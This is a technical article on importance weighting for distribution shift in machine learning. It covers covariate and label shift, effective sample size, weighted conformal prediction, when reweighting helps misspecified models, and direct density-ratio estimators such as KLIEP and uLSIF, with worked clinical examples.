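# Importance weighting under gradual input shift: when online adaptation is safe and when it does harm

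## What reweighting to new inputs does and what it assumes

Importance weighting is a statistical method for drawing conclusions about one population from data on another. In machine learning, it is usually used to correct a predictive model, or estimates of the model's performance, after circumstances change. For example, a hospital might train a model on past patients' records, each containing inputs (age, blood results, a scan) and a label (whether the patient turned out to have the disease). Over months or years, the hospital's new patients come to differ from the old ones as the local population ages or a new clinic starts to refer sicker people. Importance weighting adjusts for this by giving more weight to past patients who resemble today's patients and less to those of a kind that has become rare. Online versions re-estimate the weights as new patients arrive.

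Changes like these can take a working system out of use. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used sepsis model because nurses reported getting too many. A changed mix of patients may have been the cause, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, though even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of resources. Reweighting could have helped only if the change met its assumptions.

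### How the data can change

The source distribution is the distribution of the labelled data used to build and calibrate the model. The target distribution is the distribution of the data the model is applied to. Both are distributions over pairs of an input x and a label y, and pairs can become more or less common for different reasons.

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. Clinical researchers often call this case-mix shift. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, list ageing patients and newly opened facilities among its causes. If there are more 70-year-olds than before, but those with a given set of test results still face the same risk, the shift is a covariate shift.

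Concept shift is a change in the distribution of labels given inputs. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a bedside warning system for cardiac patients, gives the example of a hospital whose staff intervene earlier than staff at the hospital that supplied the training data. Patients in the same physiological state deteriorate less often there, so a model that was accurate at the training hospital overestimates their risk.

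Label shift means the frequency of labels changes while the distribution of inputs given each label stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model built on X-rays from a period when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the share of positive predictions jumps to 5%. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray as before.

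Label shift nearly always changes the probability of each label given the inputs, which covariate shift assumes stays fixed. Suppose that cough is the only input, that 80% of pneumonia patients cough, and that 10% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 0.8%. When 5% have it, the probability is about 30%. The symptoms of the disease have not changed, but the covariate shift assumption is false. Both assumptions can hold together when the input fully determines the label. Lipton and colleagues take a rule of thumb from earlier work on causality that covariate shift suits problems in which the inputs cause the label, and label shift suits problems in which the label causes the inputs. Diseases cause symptoms, so much of medical diagnosis fits label shift better. A real epidemic may fit neither assumption. Podkopaev and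 Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that mutations and partially effective vaccines also alter the symptoms.

Clinical authors vary in how they use the term "covariate shift". *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends using it for any change in the inputs, whether or not their relation to the outcome also changes, because an unmeasured factor can easily change both. That may well be more realistic for a hospital, but importance weighting needs the stricter meaning, in which the relation stays the same.

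### The identity behind the weights

Let s(x) be the frequency of input x under the source distribution and t(x) its frequency under the target. The density ratio is w(x) = t(x) / s(x), and it serves as the ideal importance weight. A loss is a number for how bad a prediction is, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, in which case the average loss is the error rate. Four steps turn an average over target patients into an average over source patients:

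1. The target average of the loss is the sum, over all inputs x, of t(x) times the average loss among target patients with input x.
2. Covariate shift makes that average loss the same among source patients with input x. A fixed model gives the same prediction for the same input, and the labels at that input have the same distribution in both populations. So the target average is the sum of t(x) times the *source* loss at x.
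3. Multiplying and dividing by s(x) gives the sum of s(x) × [t(x) / s(x)] × the source loss at x. The division makes sense only if s(x) is above zero wherever t(x) is. This condition is overlap: every input likely under the target also has positive density under the source.
4. A sum weighted by s(x) is a source average. The target average of the loss therefore equals the source average of w(x) times the loss.

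With continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum and nothing else changes. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) write out the same argument in three lines in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. The identity holds for any model, however good or bad. It also requires no target labels, because the losses come from labelled source data and the weights depend only on inputs. In practice the weights have to be estimated, which is a separate problem.

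Suppose a model's source patients are 80% younger and 20% older, while its target patients are split evenly between the two groups. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each older patient gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. If the model errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, its unweighted error on held-out source data is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. Reweighting gives 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%, which equals the target error, 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20%.

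Now suppose step 2 fails because the older patients in the target are frailer than those in the source, in ways the record does not capture, and the model errs on 30% of the target's older patients. The true target error is 17.5%. The weights depend only on age group, so they do not change, and the reweighted estimate is still 12.5%. Reweighting corrects the estimate in the right direction but closes less than half the gap between the source error and the true target error.

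Wrongly assuming covariate shift can do far more damage. For data that change in an arbitrary way, the correct weight is the ratio of the joint frequencies, t(x, y) / s(x, y), which equals the ratio for the inputs multiplied by the ratio for the labels given the inputs. Under covariate shift the second ratio is 1, so only the input ratio remains, as *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) sets out. Under label shift the joint ratio reduces instead to a ratio of label frequencies, t(y) / s(y), as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains. In the pneumonia case, that weight is 50 for a patient with the disease and about 0.95 for a patient without it. Someone who assumed covariate shift here would instead use weights of about 1.34 for patients who cough and 0.96 for those who do not. Those weights reproduce the target's share of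 coughing patients exactly, but they put the rate of pneumonia at about 0.13% when it is 5%.

Inputs alone cannot show whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes an extreme case where every label flips while the input distribution stays the same. All the density ratios are then 1, and without new labels the flip cannot be distinguished from no change. Justifying the covariate shift assumption therefore requires knowledge of how the data arose or at least a few target labels.

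Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, use a simulation to show how fine the distinction can be. The task is to predict a tumour's volume from a CT image, whose brightness also depends on the dose of a contrast agent. If researchers discard noisy images, they select on the input alone, so the relation between image and volume stays the same and reweighting is legitimate. If patients on a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, selection depends on something the image does not fully reveal. The relation between image and volume then differs between source and target, and weighting by image cannot correct the difference.

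Dockès and colleagues illustrate a failure of overlap with a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. No set of weights can give it the sex ratio of the general population. Formally, the weight for a woman is infinite, but the dataset has no women to apply it to. In the age example, a source without older patients would give every younger patient a weight of 0.5. An analyst could detect the problem by checking the average weight, which would be 0.5, when density ratios must average 1 over the source. Many implementations rescale the weights to average 1, which hides the problem and gives an estimated error of 5% when the true error is 12.5%. Overlap requires only that the source cover the target. A broader source doesn't break the identity, because the extra patients get a weight of zero.

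### What the weights cost in data

Even with correct weights, a reweighted average effectively uses fewer patients than the sample contains. The effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted sample. For 1,000 source patients in the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640, or 64% of the sample. Maia Polo and Vicente define effective sample size as a share of the sample and prove that, if the average squared weight is finite, this share approaches a value determined by how far the target distribution diverges from the source as the sample grows.

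A gradual drift towards older patients, with the model and the source data fixed, would look like this:

| Older patients in the target | Weights (younger, older) | True target error | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no shift) | 1 and 1 | 8% | 100% |
| 35% | 0.81 and 1.75 | 10.25% | 88% |
| 50% | 0.625 and 2.5 | 12.5% | 64% |
| 80% | 0.25 and 4 | 17% | 31% |

The reweighted estimate is right on average in every row, but it gets noisier further down the table. The effective sample size is only a heuristic for this noise, because it is computed from the weights alone, without the losses. In the half-and-half row, the effective sample size is 640, but a direct calculation of the variance shows that the weighted error estimate from 1,000 source patients is about as precise as an unweighted estimate from about 440 target patients. The two figures differ because older patients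 have both the large weights and most of the errors.

### Training loss, error estimate and prediction set

The same weights can be used in three different calculations, and whether reweighting "works" depends heavily on which one is meant.

Weighting the training loss changes the fitted model. Errors on patients who are common in the target count more during fitting, and most standard learning algorithms accept such weights without modification. Elayan and colleagues do this with a Swedish heart registry, weighting earlier patients by their resemblance to recent ones. Whether weighting improves the predictions depends on the model. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, the 2000 paper on which most later work builds, shows that the density ratio is the best weight in large samples when the model is misspecified, meaning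 that the model class does not contain the true relation between inputs and labels.

Weighting the error estimate raises it from 8% to 12.5% in the example, but does not change the model or the mistakes it makes. The weighted estimate is useful for decisions such as whether to retrain a model, which of two models to deploy, or whether to withdraw one.

Weighting can also adjust a prediction set, which is a set of labels given in place of a single prediction, such as an interval for a patient's blood pressure. The coverage of the set is the probability that it contains the true label. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) starts from split conformal prediction, a common way to build such sets. The analyst fits a model on one part of the data and holds out another part, the calibration set. For each calibration patient, the analyst computes a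 nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true label fits the model's prediction. For numerical labels, this is usually the absolute error. With 99 calibration patients and a desired coverage of 90%, the analyst takes the 90th smallest score and gives every new patient an interval that extends that far on either side of the prediction. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It is therefore no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score with a probability of at least 90%, and whenever this happens the interval contains the true label. This guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the model or the shape of the distribution.

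Conformal prediction requires the new patient to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Coverage, like error, is an average over patients, so it changes when the mix of patients changes. In the example, intervals that cover 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones cover 90% of patients on the source and 82.5% on the target. Tibshirani and colleagues measured a drop of about this size on real data. Over 5,000 random splits of a dataset on the noise of aircraft wing sections, intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% covered 90.2% of ordinary test points and 82.2% of test points from a shifted input distribution. Weighted conformal prediction addresses this by giving the calibration scores importance weights before picking the cut-off. This changes the width of each interval but leaves its centre where the model put it.

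### Size and harm

The size of a shift and the harm it does are separate properties, so a large shift is not necessarily dangerous. Much confusion about monitoring comes from treating the two as one.

A shift is mild if it is small enough, and leaves enough overlap, for someone to estimate and use the weights, and extreme otherwise. The boundary is not sharp, but the effective sample size is one rough gauge. A shift of any size is benign if error and coverage stay within the tolerated limits, and harmful otherwise. Podkopaev and Ramdas define harm precisely for error. The user sets a tolerance in advance, and a shift is harmful if the target error exceeds the source error by more than that tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the move to half older patients is harmful because the error rises by 4.5 points. If the model erred on 8% of patients in both age groups, the same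 move would be benign.

Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate a large benign shift with two well-separated classes. The share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but a model that tells the classes apart on the source still does so on the target. A small shift can, however, raise the error substantially. For example, a rare group might make up 2% of source patients and 8% of target patients, with a model that errs on 80% of that group and 5% of everyone else. The error then rises from 6.5% to 11%. This is the same 4.5-point increase as in the age example, but the effective sample size is about 84%, compared with 64% in that example.

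Hospital data also show that how dramatic a change looks does not always match its effect. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive one, the researchers' detector found no shift. At another hospital, the detector did flag changes in how many D-dimer and BNP tests (markers of clotting and heart failure) doctors ordered, and the model became markedly worse at ranking respiratory patients by risk. Models from academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the reverse, even though both directions involve the same two populations.

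Once a system adapts, whether a shift does harm can also depend on timing. *WATCH* (2025), which proposes a method for monitoring deployed models, calls a covariate shift "moderate" if it is harmful at first, because too few new inputs have arrived to estimate the density ratio, and becomes benign once enough have. The shift can become benign even if the target distribution stays the same, because the estimate of the weights improves.

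## Reweighting the predictor: when it improves accuracy and when it adds noise

Even with exact density ratios, refitting a model on reweighted data can make its predictions worse. Weighting pulls the fit towards inputs that are common in the target, which helps if the model cannot fit every input well. It also makes the fit depend on fewer examples, which adds noise. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how far the model class is from the truth and how much labelled data there is.

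### Full, partial and no weighting

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, chooses the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the total loss over the examples, where an example's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its observed label. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its input. A convenient family of weights is the density ratio raised to a power, w(x)^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 every weight is 1, which gives the ordinary fit. Increasing λ strengthens the correction until, at λ = 1, the fit uses the full density ratio.

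In the hospital example where half the target patients are older, setting λ = 0.5 changes the weights from 0.625 to about 0.79 for younger patients and from 2.5 to about 1.58 for older ones. Fitting with these weights amounts to fitting for a population in which a third of patients are older, compared with 20% in the source and 50% in the target. The effective sample size is 90% of the sample, up from 64% with full weighting. Partial weighting therefore moves the age mix a little under half of the way to the target, while reducing the effective sample size by a little over a quarter as much as full weighting does.

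Shimodaira shows that full weighting is best in large samples if the model is misspecified, but that no weighting is best if the model is correctly specified. In moderate samples, partial weighting is best, and Shimodaira selects the weights with an information criterion, a formula that uses the fitting data to estimate the expected loss.

### Why a correct model needs no weights

For any single input, the true label distribution has the highest expected log-likelihood of all the distributions a model could assign (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). If the model class contains the truth, one set of parameters gives the true distribution at every input. Reweighting the inputs cannot change which parameters are best, because these are already best at each input separately. The weighted and unweighted fits then approach the same answer as the sample grows, and differ only in how noisy they are at a given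 sample size.

The unweighted fit is less noisy than the weighted one. Unequal weights make the fit depend more on some examples than others, and there is no statistical reason to do this if all labels are equally noisy. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, prove a version of this for least squares, which is maximum likelihood with normally distributed noise. When their linear model is correct, the unweighted fit's expected error on the target is no higher than that of any fit with λ above 0.

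A misspecified model has no parameters that are best everywhere. It has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where.

### A line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation is y = x² plus noise, the model is a straight line, and inputs are uniform on [0, 1] in the source and on [0.5, 1] in the target. The density ratio is 2 in the upper half of the source interval and 0 in the lower half, so full weighting discards every example below 0.5.

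With unlimited source data, unweighted least squares gives the line y = x − 1/6. The gap between the curve and this line is (x − 1/2)² − 1/12, which is symmetric around 1/2, so its average square is 1/180 on both the source and the target. Weighted least squares gives y = 1.5x − 13/24, with an average squared gap of 1/2880 on the target, 16 times smaller. However, the weighted line's average squared gap on the source is 121/2880, about 7.6 times that of the unweighted line, which would matter if the drift later reversed.

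With limited data, noise in the labels makes the fitted line wobble. If there are n source examples and the noise has variance σ², the wobble adds about 2σ²/n to the squared error of the unweighted line on the target. It adds about 4σ²/n for the weighted line, which uses half as many examples. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the totals are:

| Source examples | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
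|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0156 | 0.0203 |
| 100 | 0.0106 | 0.0103 |
| 200 | 0.0081 | 0.0053 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 0.0013 |

The two methods have equal error at about 384σ² examples, which is 96 here. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise would raise that number to 384. If the true function were a line, neither fit would have any approximation error, and weighting would double the error from noise at every sample size.

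Partial weighting does not help in this example. A weight of 0 stays 0 for any exponent λ above 0, and the other weights are all equal, so every such λ produces the same line. An exponent can soften the correction only where a group of inputs is rarer in the target but still present.

### How far the result for correct models reaches

Shimodaira's result for correct models holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and it compares ordinary maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) remove both restrictions for a broad range of models with a fixed number of parameters, including linear and logistic regression. They prove that no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case, and they give its error for finite samples.

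Ge and colleagues show that the excess loss of an unweighted fit on the target is at most of the order of Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n once n passes a threshold. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target, which measure how precisely a typical input from each distribution determines the parameters. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a straight line with a target on [0.5, 1], the trace is 2, the same as with no shift. For a narrower target on [0.9, 1], it rises to about 3.4, so noise adds about 3.4σ²/n to the squared error. A weighted fit would keep only a tenth of the examples, so noise would add 20σ²/n. The bound holds even if the density ratio is unbounded. If the true relationship is a straight line, examples from anywhere on it help to locate the rest.

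Ge and colleagues argue that this case is becoming more relevant because modern models have so many parameters that they come close to containing the truth. The argument is reasonable, but how close a model needs to come depends on the sample size. In the example of the curve, the unweighted line's approximation error of 1/180 is only about 2% of the noise variance of 1/4, and most analysts would call the fit good. But beyond about 100 examples, it makes up most of the excess error, because more data reduce the error from noise but not the approximation error. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues find that the ranking can reverse, with weighted maximum likelihood optimal under certain worst-case forms of misspecification as long as the density ratio is bounded.

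### The second moment of the weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show how much noise the weights can add for any model whose loss lies between 0 and 1. They take the weights as known. The key quantity is the second moment E[w²], the average squared weight over the source, and the argument for a single model has four steps:

1. The weighted loss of one source example is w(x) times its loss, and its expected value is the target error.
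2. The variance of the weighted loss is at most the average of its square, which is the source average of w² times the squared loss.
3. Since the loss never exceeds 1, that average is at most E[w²].
4. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its expected value, turns the variance into a guarantee.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result for m source examples with a largest weight of M is

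target error ≤ weighted error + 2M log(1/δ) / (3m) + √(2 E[w²] log(1/δ) / m).

In large samples, the second moment of the weights matters more than the largest weight, because it appears in the term that shrinks as 1/√m, while the largest weight appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/m. Density ratios average 1, so the effective sample size, as a share of m, approaches 1/E[w²] as the sample grows. The 1/√m term is therefore the same as it would be with m/E[w²] unweighted examples.

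In the hospital example, E[w²] is 1.5625. With 1,000 source patients and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees a target error at most about 10.2 percentage points above the weighted estimate. With no shift and no weights, the margin would be 7.9 points. The actual standard deviation of the weighted estimate is only about 1.6 points, so the bound is much too loose to use as a forecast of the error. If the model is chosen from many candidates, the logarithm of their number is added to log(1/δ) in both terms, so a larger model class widens the margin more when the weights are larger.

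Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on the second moment, so this dependence is not just a product of the proof method. If a class contains a model that always errs, then with a small but fixed probability, the weighted and true errors of some model in the class differ by at least √((E[w²] − 1) / (4m)).

The second moment of the weights, E[w²], grows slowly at first and then very fast as the target drifts. If the source and target are normal distributions with the same spread and the target's mean has drifted by d standard deviations, E[w²] equals e^(d²). That is about 1.3 after half a standard deviation, 2.7 after one and 55 after two. Cortes and colleagues find that, for two normal distributions, E[w²] is infinite unless the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's.

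A two-dimensional task illustrates the condition. Source and target are each a mixture of two normal clusters, one of them shared. Importance-weighted learning converges fairly fast when the source spread is 0.75 times the target's, but at 0.3 times the error stays near 50% even after 5,000 training points. The weights are exactly right in both cases. With the narrower source, however, a few rare points carry most of the total weight, so the choice of classifier depends on where those points happen to fall.

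One of their remedies adjusts the strength of the weighting, as an exponent does. It sorts the examples into groups by the size of their weights and gives each example the average weight of its group. The weighting ranges from none, with a single group, to full, with one example per group. With the number of groups chosen by cross-validation, the error fell faster than with the full weights. Cutting off the largest weights, a more common remedy, did not help in the same experiment.

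### Flexible models

Kernel ridge regression fits a function built from similarities to the training inputs, with a penalty that discourages overly complicated functions. It is a useful test case because, depending on the similarity measure, the model can be a straight line or something far more flexible. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that the fit always approaches the function in the model class nearest to the truth, where distance is averaged over source inputs if the fit is unweighted and over target inputs if it is weighted by density ratios. If the class contains the truth, both fits approach the truth itself.

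This extends the classic result for simple models. It also explains why several studies of flexible models had found weighting unnecessary, because most of them assumed that the model class contained the true function. Flexible classes can be misspecified too. A class of smooth functions does not contain a function with a sudden jump, and jumps are common in medicine, for example where doctors start a treatment once a reading passes a fixed threshold. Gogolashvili and colleagues also suggest that larger models seem more robust to covariate shift because their extra capacity brings the model class closer to the true function, which leaves less approximation error for the weights to redistribute.

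Weights can matter even when a flexible model is correct. Ge and colleagues contrast their theorem with results by Ma and co-authors on kernel ridge regression. When the density ratio is bounded, the unweighted version with a well-chosen penalty is optimal for a large family of kernel models. When the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, a version with truncated weights is optimal, and the unweighted fit can be suboptimal. This is probably because examples far from the target's inputs provide little information for fitting a flexible model near those inputs, whereas they help fit a straight line everywhere.

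### Neural networks

A neural network with more parameters than training examples can often fit every training label. Fitting one example then does not require a worse fit on another, so it is not obvious that importance weights should have any effect.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested importance weighting on networks that tell cats from dogs, trained on 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted one class more heavily than the other, in ratios of up to 256 to 1 in either direction, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that a network classified as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that share. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that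 differed only in their random starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels, so that the classes were no longer cleanly separable in reality, made little difference as long as the network could still fit the sample.

The experiments weighted examples by class, which is the correction for label shift, so they are only indirect evidence about density ratios that vary with the input. The explanation below, however, applies to any positive weights. Byrd and Lipton note that users typically fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, for three or four epochs, but the most heavily weighted versions in their BERT experiment took more than 100 epochs to settle. The effect of the weights fades so slowly that they will still affect a model trained briefly.

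Theory for linear classifiers suggests why the effect fades. Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label. For an example that the network classifies correctly and confidently, this loss is close to e^(−m), where the margin m measures how far the network's output lies on the correct side. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives e^(−(m − log w)), which is the same as reducing the margin by log w. A weight of 256 reduces it by only about 5.5. Once the training data are separated, further training keeps increasing the margins, so this fixed reduction matters less and less. In the limit, a linear classifier approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, whatever the examples' weights.

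Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain formally why the effect of weighting fades, based on gradient descent's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Under this theory, weighting can still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the weights' influence on the generalisation bound then depends on how they affect the margin and how they balance source and target.

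Most of the proposed remedies stop the margins from growing, or avoid weights altogether. Early stopping preserves the effect of the weights, but the strength of that effect then depends on the stopping time. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restores part of the effect, by an amount that depends on the size of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton rightly call this perplexing, since neither the stopping time nor the penalty is related to the shift. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, restored it in one type of network, and the reasons remain unclear. Leaving out some examples of one class changed the predictions noticeably, so discarding data can work where down-weighting does not, at least if there is plenty of data.

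Another option is to use a loss that falls off as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. Doubling every margin then divides every example's loss by the same factor, so the weights keep the same relative influence however long training continues.

The 2018 finding is best read as a warning about training to a perfect fit, since later theory gives no general reason to drop weights from neural networks. Weighting may still help a network that stops short of a perfect fit or cannot fully represent the true function. How strongly to weight such a network remains an open question. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues limited their theory of weighting strength to linear models with a fixed number of terms and left flexible methods to future work. None of this affects weighted error estimates on held-out data, because the losses there are not close to zero.

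### Averaging over several exponents

The best exponent depends on the noise, the misspecification and the size of the shift, none of which the analyst knows. The usual approach is to pick one value, either with an information criterion or with importance-weighted cross-validation, which weights the losses on held-out source examples so that they estimate the target error. Zhang and colleagues instead combine the fits from several exponents:

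1. Estimate the density ratio at each source input, using unlabelled inputs from the target.
2. Fit 11 linear models by weighted least squares, with λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
3. Give each model a share, with the shares adding up to 1, so as to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the average squared difference, over target inputs, between the combined prediction and that of the fully weighted model. The second is a penalty for noise that the combined model shares with the fully weighted one.
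4. Predict with the resulting average.

The fully weighted model is the reference because it is the only one of the 11 aimed exactly at the target. Because it is noisy, a combination can come close to it merely by reproducing its noise, and the penalty corrects for that. Multiplying the penalty by 2 makes the criterion a nearly unbiased estimate of the target error, apart from a constant. Multiplying it by log n, where n is the smaller of the source and target sample sizes, favours the less heavily weighted models.

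The user can combine the fits without knowing whether the linear model is correct. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the model is misspecified, the combination's error approaches that of the best possible combination of the same fits. If the model is correct and the multiplier grows with the sample size, as log n does, the shares concentrate on exponents near 0.

Their main simulation has six inputs and a true relation with cubic and interaction terms that the linear model omits. They drew between 50 and 200 source examples and 1,000 unlabelled target inputs, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The unweighted fit did well when the sample was small and the labels were noisy, and heavier weighting did relatively better as the noise fell. The average with the log n penalty remained competitive throughout. The effective sample size helps to explain this pattern. With the exact density ratios,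 it is about 15% of the sample for the milder shift and 9% for the stronger one, so 50 source examples are equivalent to roughly seven or five, for a model with seven coefficients.

A second simulation used a correct model. The average share of the unweighted fit rose towards 1 as the source sample grew from 25 to 1,600, but it rose more slowly when the shift was stronger.

The real-data test concerns a gradual shift of the kind a deployed model might meet. The task is to predict birth weight from details of the mother and the pregnancy, with American births in 2016 as the source and births in 2024 as the target. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Zhang and colleagues compared ten methods on 1,000 labelled births from 2024. The table gives the average gap between a method's squared error and that of whichever method did best in the same repetition, in hundredths of a square kilogram:

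| Source births | Averaged, log n penalty | One exponent, by cross-validation | Unweighted | Fully weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.261 | 0.349 |
| 150 | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.183 |
| 200 | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

Averaging had the smallest gap at every sample size. The last two columns, which are more useful for deciding whether to reweight at all, show that ignoring the eight-year shift beat fully correcting for it at every sample size, although the difference had almost disappeared by 200 births. This would be expected if the linear model is slightly wrong and the samples are too small for that error to matter.

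The differences are also small in practical terms. Birth weights have a standard deviation of about 0.5 kg, or a variance of about 0.25 kg², while averaging improves on the unweighted fit by less than 0.001 kg². The national files hold millions of births, so an analyst would rarely be limited to 200. The comparison is more relevant to a single clinic with few labelled cases.

The guarantee for misspecified models requires that the density ratio be bounded and that the error in its estimates become negligible compared with the smallest approximation error any combination can reach. The second condition is hardest to meet when the model is nearly right, because the approximation error is then very small and the error in the weights must be much smaller still.

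## Estimating the weights while the inputs drift

Most of the results so far assume the density ratio is known. In practice, a hospital must estimate it from the inputs of its source patients and those of its recent patients. If the mix of patients keeps drifting, the sample of recent patients is always either small or partly out of date.

### Why the ratio is easier to estimate than the densities

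The obvious approach is to estimate the target and source densities separately and divide the first by the second. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) mentions the Parzen estimator for this purpose, which places a small bump on each observed input and adds up the bumps. But dividing by an estimated quantity tends to enlarge the error, as *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) notes. If the target density at some input is 0.04 and the source density is 0.02, the weight should be 2, but an error of 0.01 in the source estimate changes it to 4 or 1.33. Where the densities are 1 and 0.5, the same error changes the weight only to 2.04 or 1.96. The weights are therefore least accurate where source examples are scarce, which is also where weights tend to be large.

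Estimating both densities also means learning detail that cancels when one is divided by the other. In the hospital example, older patients make up 20% of the source and 50% of the target. Blood results may have a complicated distribution within each age group, but if only the age mix has changed, that distribution appears in both densities and cancels. The ratio then takes only two values, 0.625 for younger patients and 2.5 for older ones. Direct methods estimate the ratio without estimating either density.

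### Four direct estimators

**Kernel mean matching.** Correct weights make every weighted source average equal to the corresponding target average. The simplest direct methods look for weights that match only a few of these averages, such as mean age. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* notes that matching a finite number of moments may not give the correct weights, even with unlimited data. For example, if source patients are aged 40, 60 and 80 in equal numbers and all target patients are 60, equal weights match the mean age exactly, but the correct weights are 0, 3 and 0. Kernel mean matching represents each input by its similarity to every possible input, usually with a Gaussian kernel, which makes similarity fall off smoothly with distance. Matching the average of these representations matches all moments at once. The method produces weights only for the source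 examples, not a function that can weight new inputs.

**KLIEP.** The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure fits a function r(x) to the ratio. Multiplying the source density by r(x) should give the target density, so KLIEP minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, from the target density to that product. In the derivation in *Direct Learning of Sparse Changes in Markov Networks by Density Ratio Estimation* (2013), the only part of the divergence that depends on r is the target average of log r(x). The problem becomes:

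maximise the average of log r(x) over target inputs, subject to r(x) ≥ 0 and an average of r(x) over source inputs equal to 1.

Without the last condition, multiplying r by 10 would always look like an improvement. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) gives the usual version, in which r is a sum of non-negative basis functions with non-negative coefficients. This makes the problem convex, so a standard optimiser can find the best solution. With one basis function per age group, KLIEP maximises 0.5 log r(young) + 0.5 log r(old) subject to 0.8 r(young) + 0.2 r(old) = 1. The solution is r(young) = 0.625 and r(old) = 2.5, which are the correct weights.

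**Least-squares fitting.** This method minimises the average squared gap between r(x) and the true ratio w(x) over the source. Expanding the square gives a term in w², which does not depend on r, and a cross term, the source average of r(x)w(x). By the identity behind importance weighting, the cross term equals the target average of r(x). The unknown ratio therefore drops out of the objective:

½ × (source average of r(x)²) − (target average of r(x)).

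The unconstrained version, uLSIF, allows coefficients of any sign and adds a penalty on their squares. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) shows that its solution and its leave-one-out cross-validation score both have closed forms, so choosing the penalty takes little computation. If r(x) is a sum of basis functions φ_j(x) with coefficients α_j, then α = (H + λI)⁻¹h, where H holds the source averages of the products φ_i(x)φ_j(x), h holds the target averages of φ_j(x), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the age example, λ = 0 gives the exact weights, while λ = 0.1 gives 0.56 and 1.67. The penalty shrinks the larger weight more, and the weights now average 0.78 over the source instead of 1.

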